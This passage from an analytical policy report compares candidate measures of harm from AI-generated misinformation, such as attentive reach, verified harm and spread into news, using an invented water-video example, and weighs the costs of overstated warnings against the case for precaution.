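| Shanghai AI Lab's tests | No | Conversation required | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU code of practice | In the definition | No set method | In the definition | In the definition | Estimate required | No set method |
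| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No estimate | No estimate | Yes, from other studies | Limited real-world evidence | No estimate | In some studies it reviews |

### Six candidate measures

Assessors could use several measures that track harm more closely than view counts do. The last column of the next table shows their values for the invented water video from the first section, which had 10 million views. In this invented case, a false rumor would have persuaded 90,000 of the video's 120,000 new believers anyway. Police confirm 80 threats, a quarter of which would not have happened without the video.

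| Measure | Formula | Data needed | Water video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive reach | Number of people with tᵢ ≥ T | tᵢ, the time the claim was on person i's screen; T, the minimum time | 1,600,000 people |
| Receptive audience | Σ xᵢpᵢ | xᵢ, attentive people in group i; pᵢ, the share of that group who believe the claim in a survey | 480,000 people |
| People persuaded beyond the non-AI baseline | Σ (xᵢdᵢ − yᵢhᵢ) | xᵢ and dᵢ, the audience and change in belief for the AI item; yᵢ and hᵢ, the same for its human-made substitute | 30,000 people |
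| Exposure among the most exposed 1% | E₁ / E | E₁, views by the most exposed 1% of people; E, all views | 2.8% of views |
| Verified harm | Σ qₖsₖ | sₖ, the confirmed loss or injury in case k; qₖ, the chance it would not have happened without AI | 20 threats |
| Spread into news or official decisions | k / n | n, items tracked; k, items that a news outlet or official repeated or acted on as true | 0 or 1 for a single item |

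Attentive reach would exclude repeat views and the shortest glances. But no single minimum viewing time suits every item, because false claims appear at different points in different items. A platform that sets its own minimum could choose one that makes its figures look good. Accurately counting each person only once would also require tracking people across devices and platforms, which seriously intrudes on their privacy.

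Measuring exposure among the most exposed 1% raises an even greater privacy problem. In the Twitter study of the 2016 election, that group was about 15 people. Their feeds could reveal their politics or health, and someone might be able to identify them. The group's share of all exposures can also mislead, because it would rise to 100% if a platform stopped showing fakes to everyone else, even though nobody saw more fakes than before. Also reporting the group's average number of exposures would fix this, but a high average would not show that people had changed their minds.

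The main weakness of the receptive audience as a measure is that it includes people who already believed the claim. In the water example, 360,000 of the 480,000 people counted already believed it. Tokita and colleagues also counted everyone exposed, whether or not they paid attention, which would raise the result here to 1,200,000. The surveys are also expensive, because estimating belief to within 5 percentage points in each of seven political groups would take about 2,700 respondents per item, compared with about 90 in their study.

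Subtracting the non-AI baseline accounts for existing beliefs, but nobody can observe the audience that the non-AI substitute would have had. An assessor who wanted a low estimate could choose an unusually persuasive human-made item for comparison. If about 30% of people believe a claim, the experiment would also need roughly 33,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in belief between people shown an AI image and people shown an old photograph.

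Verified harm is the hardest measure to dismiss because it starts from real victims. But investigators can count only harm that is reported and that they can trace, so a country with poor records would appear safer than it is. The result also depends heavily on q, the share of harm that would not have happened without AI. If q is 10% for the AI-related fraud losses reported to the FBI, AI caused about $90 million of those losses, and if q is 50%, it caused about $450 million. Threats, deaths and financial losses also need separate totals, unless the assessor assigns a dollar value to threats and deaths.

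Analysts can track the spread of misinformation into news and official decisions relatively easily, since newspapers and parliaments publish most of the information they need. An operator can also easily inflate this measure by placing an article on a site that publishes without staff review and calling it news coverage. A stricter definition of a news outlet would help, but the measure would still miss a minister who privately believed a fake and never mentioned it. As with the Breakout Scale, an analyst would have to judge how much influence each case had.

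### The costs of overstated warnings

Exaggerated warnings about misinformation can themselves do damage, so overestimating harm is not necessarily safer than underestimating it. In a US survey experiment by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, alarming messages about disinformation reduced people's satisfaction with democracy, made them see disinformation as a greater threat, and increased their support for strict limits on online speech.

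A warning can also reach far more people than the fake it describes. Suppose a fake persuades 10,000 people, and 5 million people read a news report that it has "millions of views". If the report makes 1% of its readers wrongly doubt genuine footage, it misleads 50,000 people, five times as many as the fake.

This evidence has the same limits as the persuasion experiments, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch made sure that participants saw the warnings, while many readers scroll past them. Warnings can also help, as the International Panel on the Information Environment found with early corrections. Correcting a specific fake is therefore easier to defend than raising a general alarm about AI.

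### The case for precaution

Short experiments are bad at detecting slow effects. If AI-made content shifted an opinion by 0.1 percentage points a month, the shift would be only 0.2 points after eight weeks but 6 points after five years. In the eight-week chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues, the estimated one-point shift in a vote was indistinguishable from zero. Detecting a 0.2-point shift would take about 25 times as many participants as detecting a one-point shift.

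Some developers recognize this problem. Shanghai AI Lab says its single-session tests cannot fully assess its "red line" for severe mass manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals could add up to large harm across society. The *Framework* paper predicts that chatbots will become more persuasive as users come to trust them. Assessors who wait for clear proof of such effects might find it only after an election or a public health campaign has failed.

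OpenAI says in its governance framework that, as a precaution against other risks, it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. Applying the same rule to manipulation would be difficult, because OpenAI has set no threshold for it. The rule could also justify almost any restriction, since no experiment can rule out every slow effect. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that people who received more persuasive messages changed their minds more, which is some evidence against assuming that small effects add up.

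However, developers can take precautions without alarming the public with claims that millions of people have been fooled. They can test how persuasive a model is before each release, limit automated political messaging and keep the records that a five-year study would need. These steps cost money, and keeping records of conversations creates privacy risks, but the steps are much easier to reverse than a loss of trust in genuine news.
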